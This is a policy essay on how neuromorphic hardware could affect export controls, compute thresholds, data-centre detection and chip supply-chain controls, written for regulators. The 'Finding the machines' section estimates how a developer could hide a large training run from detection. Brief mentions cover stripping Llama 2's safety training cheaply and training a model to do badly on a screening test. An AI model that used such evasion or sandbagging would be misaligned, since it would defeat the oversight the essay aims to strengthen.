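One export control seems to name neuromorphic hardware. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, lists "neural computers" in category 4A004. The US and EU lists have the same category. The category has no performance threshold, so even a very slow machine could qualify.

The definition covers devices that "mimic the behaviour of a neuron or a collection of neurons" and whose distinguishing feature is the hardware's ability to "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on earlier data. The hardware therefore has to learn as well as imitate neurons.

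| Chip | Imitates neurons | Changes weights from earlier data | Changes the number of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reassigning synapses |
| Loihi and Loihi 2 | Yes | Yes | Arguably, by setting weights to zero |
| Akida | Partly | Yes, in the final layer | Arguably, by adding categories |
| TrueNorth | Yes | No | No |
| NorthPole | No | No | No |

BrainScaleS-2 fits best, though a program on its processors makes the changes. Loihi fits if a weight of zero counts as a missing connection, or if changing the weights alone is enough. Akida fits less well, especially when it runs a conventional network with fixed weights. NorthPole does not fit because it only runs finished networks.

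It is also unclear whether 4A004 covers a chip sold by itself. The category covers computers and components specially designed for them. Hala Point is plainly a computer, but an Akida chip in a smart meter might count only as an integrated circuit. No public ruling appears to settle how the category applies to any of these chips.

The *Classification Details* page for 4A004 lists national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for the US control, along with two exceptions that allow some exports without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) revised the category to follow changes to the Wassenaar list. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) refers to a newer part, 4A004.z. Parallel entries suggest that this part covers neural computers that also exceed the limits in 3A090 or its counterpart for computers. Apart from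 that part, the definition depends more on a chip's ability to learn than on its computing power.

### A learner as efficient as a person

Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough, given the right software. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to

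10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore reach an adult's abilities using a tenth of the computing power set by the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of that set by California's threshold. That amount would still be above the EU's 10²³ mark for a general-purpose model.

Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance is extremely uncertain. One of his methods multiplies the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second would be needed at just under 10%.

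| FLOP a second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | A thousandth |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | A tenth |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Ten times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 100,000 times |

The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person began to learn. If an AI had to rediscover what evolution supplied, its training could take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith was also estimating the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, which may differ from the computation needed to learn them, and nobody has an algorithm that learns as much as a person from as little experience.

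If someone found one, it would not need neuromorphic hardware to stay under the threshold. At the speed in the Commission's example, a thousand H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 days. Hala Point would take about 42 years to perform as many operations at its lower count of 760 trillion a second, which is close to Carlsmith's estimate for a single brain.

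## What success would do to controls on chips and data centres

Hala Point is far too slow to train a large model, so it does not threaten rules based on computing power. A much better machine might, because these rules depend on facts about today's AI chips that could stop being true.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four facts that make computing power easier to control. Large AI systems need data centres that are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies can make the best chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

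Compute is already hard to measure on chips that skip calculations or learn continuously. Sastry and colleagues mention neuromorphic chips only in a footnote. They describe the chips as useful mainly for inference and likely to need the same silicon supply chain as conventional chips in the short term, and both points still hold.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) goes much further and calls compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware. Its main example, NorthPole, is a poor one because the chip does dense arithmetic that regulators can easily count. NorthPole also only runs models trained on GPUs, so a training threshold would apply to them as usual.

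### Finding the machines

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Anthropic uses at Amazon's New Carlisle site. It could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Hala Point draws at most 2.6 kilowatts, about 1/400,000 of New Carlisle's capacity.

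This comparison is a poor measure of efficiency, because Hala Point does far less work. If we count only the operations it performs, its peak 8-bit speed is about 0.4 times that of one H100. Matching the H100 would take 2.6 Hala Points, which would draw about five times as much power as the GPU and its share of a server. By Intel's figure, which almost certainly includes skipped operations, Hala Point would need about a fifth of the GPU's power to match its speed.

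To estimate how efficient a machine would have to be to hide a large training run, suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in 90 days. At the speed in the European Commission's example, this would take about 26,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so the servers would draw about 33 megawatts in total.

| Operations per unit of energy, compared with the H100 | Power for the same run |
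|---|---|
| The same | 33 megawatts |
| 10 times | 3.3 megawatts |
| 100 times | 330 kilowatts |
| 1,000 times | 33 kilowatts |
| 13,000 times | 2.6 kilowatts |

A machine that did this run on as little power as Hala Point draws would have to be about 13,000 times as efficient as the H100, and even the brain may not be that efficient. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, as Carlsmith's central estimate implies, hardware with the same efficiency would need about 260 kilowatts for this run, roughly what 200 American homes use. A load that size would be easy to hide in an ordinary commercial building.

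Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports and social media among the sources its researchers use to learn of data centres. A developer hiding a training run would avoid such publicity. In satellite images, the researchers recognise a site by its rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. A building that drew 260 kilowatts would not need unusually large installations of any of these. Its generator permits, another common source of information, would also look ordinary.

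Detection is imperfect even now. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database mostly tracks sites planned to reach at least 100 megawatts, so it could already miss the 33-megawatt run in the example. A satellite image of a data centre also cannot show which model its owner is training.

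More efficient chips do not necessarily mean smaller data centres. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about an elevenfold rise every two years. The computation GPUs offer per dollar has historically only about doubled every two years. Developers have used better chips to train larger models, and would probably do the same with neuromorphic ones. A training run of a given size would then be easier to hide, but the largest runs would still take place in large buildings.

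### Who can make the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, and it relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments can therefore restrict a great deal of computing power by controlling a few products.

Darwin3, NorthPole and several other neuromorphic chips use older processes that do not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If such chips became good at training, controls on those machines would matter much less, since factories in many countries, including China, can make 28 nm chips. But Intel does use extreme ultraviolet lithography to make Loihi 2. A chip on an older process also needs more silicon to hold the same network, so the older process is an advantage only if the chip's design saves more than the larger transistors waste.

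Extending controls to older factories would harm many industries that have nothing to do with AI, because those factories also make chips for cars, appliances and medical equipment. Controls on data-centre AI chips leave nearly all other chip users unaffected because they cover so few chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

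Limits on high-bandwidth memory would affect GPUs but not a chip that keeps its weights in its own circuits. New points of control might appear, however. A chip that stores its weights in memristors might need unusual materials and a factory that can deposit them reliably. If only two or three factories could do this, governments could watch them. The Peking University chip suggests that such control would not necessarily belong to Western countries.

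Governments could also restrict design software, because a few companies supply most of the tools for laying out large chips. However, people can copy software or keep using an old version, and analog designers need different tools from GPU designers. Restricting software would be a weaker control than restricting ASML's machines, which weigh many tonnes and need regular servicing.

### Chips in cameras and robots

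A cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but it is hard to cut off ten million cameras with different owners, especially if the cameras work offline. Sastry and colleagues expect no single actor to control most of the inference chips in phones and similar devices, and they don't consider these chips suitable for training or running the most powerful models.

Manufacturers could attach devices to AI chips that would enforce agreed limits on their use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Such a device makes sense on a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but on a sensor chip that draws less than a milliwatt, even a small security circuit could use a noticeable share of the power and add to the price.

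Communication would be the main obstacle to combining millions of these chips to train a large model. The links between chips in Hala Point carry 5 terabytes a second in total, according to Intel, or about 4.3 gigabytes a second for each chip. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second is about 1,700 times slower. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, training across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Local learning rules would reduce the traffic, but they do not yet work well enough for large models.

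### Three kinds of success

Neuromorphic chips could make inference cheap on small devices, make inference cheap in data centres, or make training cheap. These outcomes would affect controls very differently, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

**Low-energy inference on small devices** has the best evidence. Xylo used far less energy than an Arduino to recognise background sounds, and Loihi 2 generated text using about half as much energy as a Jetson. Success here would make it harder to know where people are using AI, for example in cheap surveillance cameras or drones. It would change little about who can train a powerful model. Controls on computing power already fail to restrict small models. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

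NorthPole provides some evidence that data centres could run inference with less energy. It used less energy per token than GPUs, though without spikes and with a small model. This could matter because inference takes up much of the computing power that companies use for AI. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2020 of 60% at Google and 80% to 90% from Nvidia.

A company with 1,000 megawatts of GPUs might use 800 of them for inference. If it bought neuromorphic chips that did this work on 80 megawatts, it could use all its GPUs for training, five times as many as before. More efficient inference also makes training more efficient when models learn from answers they generate, as in reinforcement learning. A model can often do better by producing many answers and choosing among them, so more efficient inference can also raise a finished model's abilities without further training,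 an improvement that a rule based only on training operations would not cover.

Cheap training would weaken present controls the most, but there is the least evidence that neuromorphic hardware can provide it. SpiNNaker2 was far slower than a GPU at training even a small keyword network, and the pole-balancing program on Loihi 2 learned only a small table. Patel and Singh still call GPUs the workhorse of training. If a new machine needed a hundredth of the energy but still cost a billion dollars, regulators could monitor its few buyers. Monitoring would be much harder if a university could afford the machine.

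### Who gains from more efficient chips

Better hardware also helps the companies that already have the most of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into the model's performance. Better chips improve fₕ. This has an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. It also has a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders can also reach higher levels than before.

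If a new chip does 100 times as many operations per dollar, a university group with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million, and a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $100 billion. The company still uses 1,000 times as much computation, so it would probably discover any dangerous new ability first, and regulators could concentrate on it and a few others. Pilz and colleagues add that large companies often design their own chips and get to use them early, which widens their lead.

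But this argument applies less well to neuromorphic hardware than to ordinary progress in GPUs, at least for inference. Large companies already save energy by batching, which means processing many inputs together, so users with a single stream of input would gain more. If small users gained 100-fold and large ones only twofold, a 1,000-fold difference in what they could compute would shrink to 20-fold. Training is different because even a small developer can batch examples.

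A lead also does not protect anyone if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself. Pilz and colleagues hope leading companies would use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before attackers do. They concede this may fail where attack is easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology. Leaders also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. A voice-controlled device that responds to only six commands gains almost nothing from a better model, and most neuromorphic products do jobs of this kind.

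A change of hardware would probably take years and leave visible signs, which would give regulators time to respond. Someone would have to design the chips, order them from a factory, install them in large numbers and write software for them. Large developers would probably adopt them first, since they can afford the engineers. Regulators would have less time if the breakthrough were a learning algorithm that developers could run within weeks on the GPUs they already own.

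### What governments could do

Regulators could base their rules on what a model can do, whatever chip it uses. Pilz and colleagues suggest making developers test large models for dangerous abilities. But a developer has to train a model before testing it, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that nobody can reliably predict when such abilities will appear. Thorough testing is also too expensive to require for every small model. Regulators can currently use training compute to decide cheaply which models to test. They could use a short screening test instead, but a developer might train a model to do badly on it.

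Governments could also require developers to report their large projects, including the hardware, spending and intended uses. This would work for established companies, whatever chips they used. But it depends on honest reports and would miss developers unknown to regulators, who would be the main concern if training became cheap. The reports would also contain trade secrets, and Sastry and colleagues warn that collecting such information creates more chances for rivals to steal it.

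Watching new hardware would give earlier warning. Each year, a national laboratory could try to train the same billion-parameter language model on the best neuromorphic machine available, and compare the time, energy and accuracy with those of a GPU. Sandia already has two suitable machines. The test would cost little compared with the machines, and even a failed training run would be informative. The test would not detect a machine that its builders kept secret.

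*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter system. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in monitored buildings. It would take 42 Hala Points to reach that limit if they were counted by the operations they perform, or two if they were counted by Intel's figure. The paper also proposes restricting research, because it accepts that the agreement would fail if a method that needed far less computing power succeeded. Restricting research on neuromorphic hardware could affect neuroscientists and makers of medical sensors, whose work inspectors would find hard to tell from research on general AI.

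Updating export lists is the most familiar response. In the US, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* labels an item EAR99 if no entry describes it, and exporters can usually ship such items without a licence. A new kind of chip may therefore start out almost uncontrolled. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing lists and thresholds at least once a year, but these reviews take staff time and make planning harder for chipmakers.

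A new entry would also need enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials to check how buyers use chips, detect smuggling and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, but provide no way to do so. Small, cheap chips would make all three harder. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that broad controls also encourage other countries to develop their own hardware. An entry for every chip that learns would burden sensor makers and give China another reason to build its own chips. It would be better to wait until a type of chip has trained a sizeable general model at a competitive cost, and then control that type quickly.
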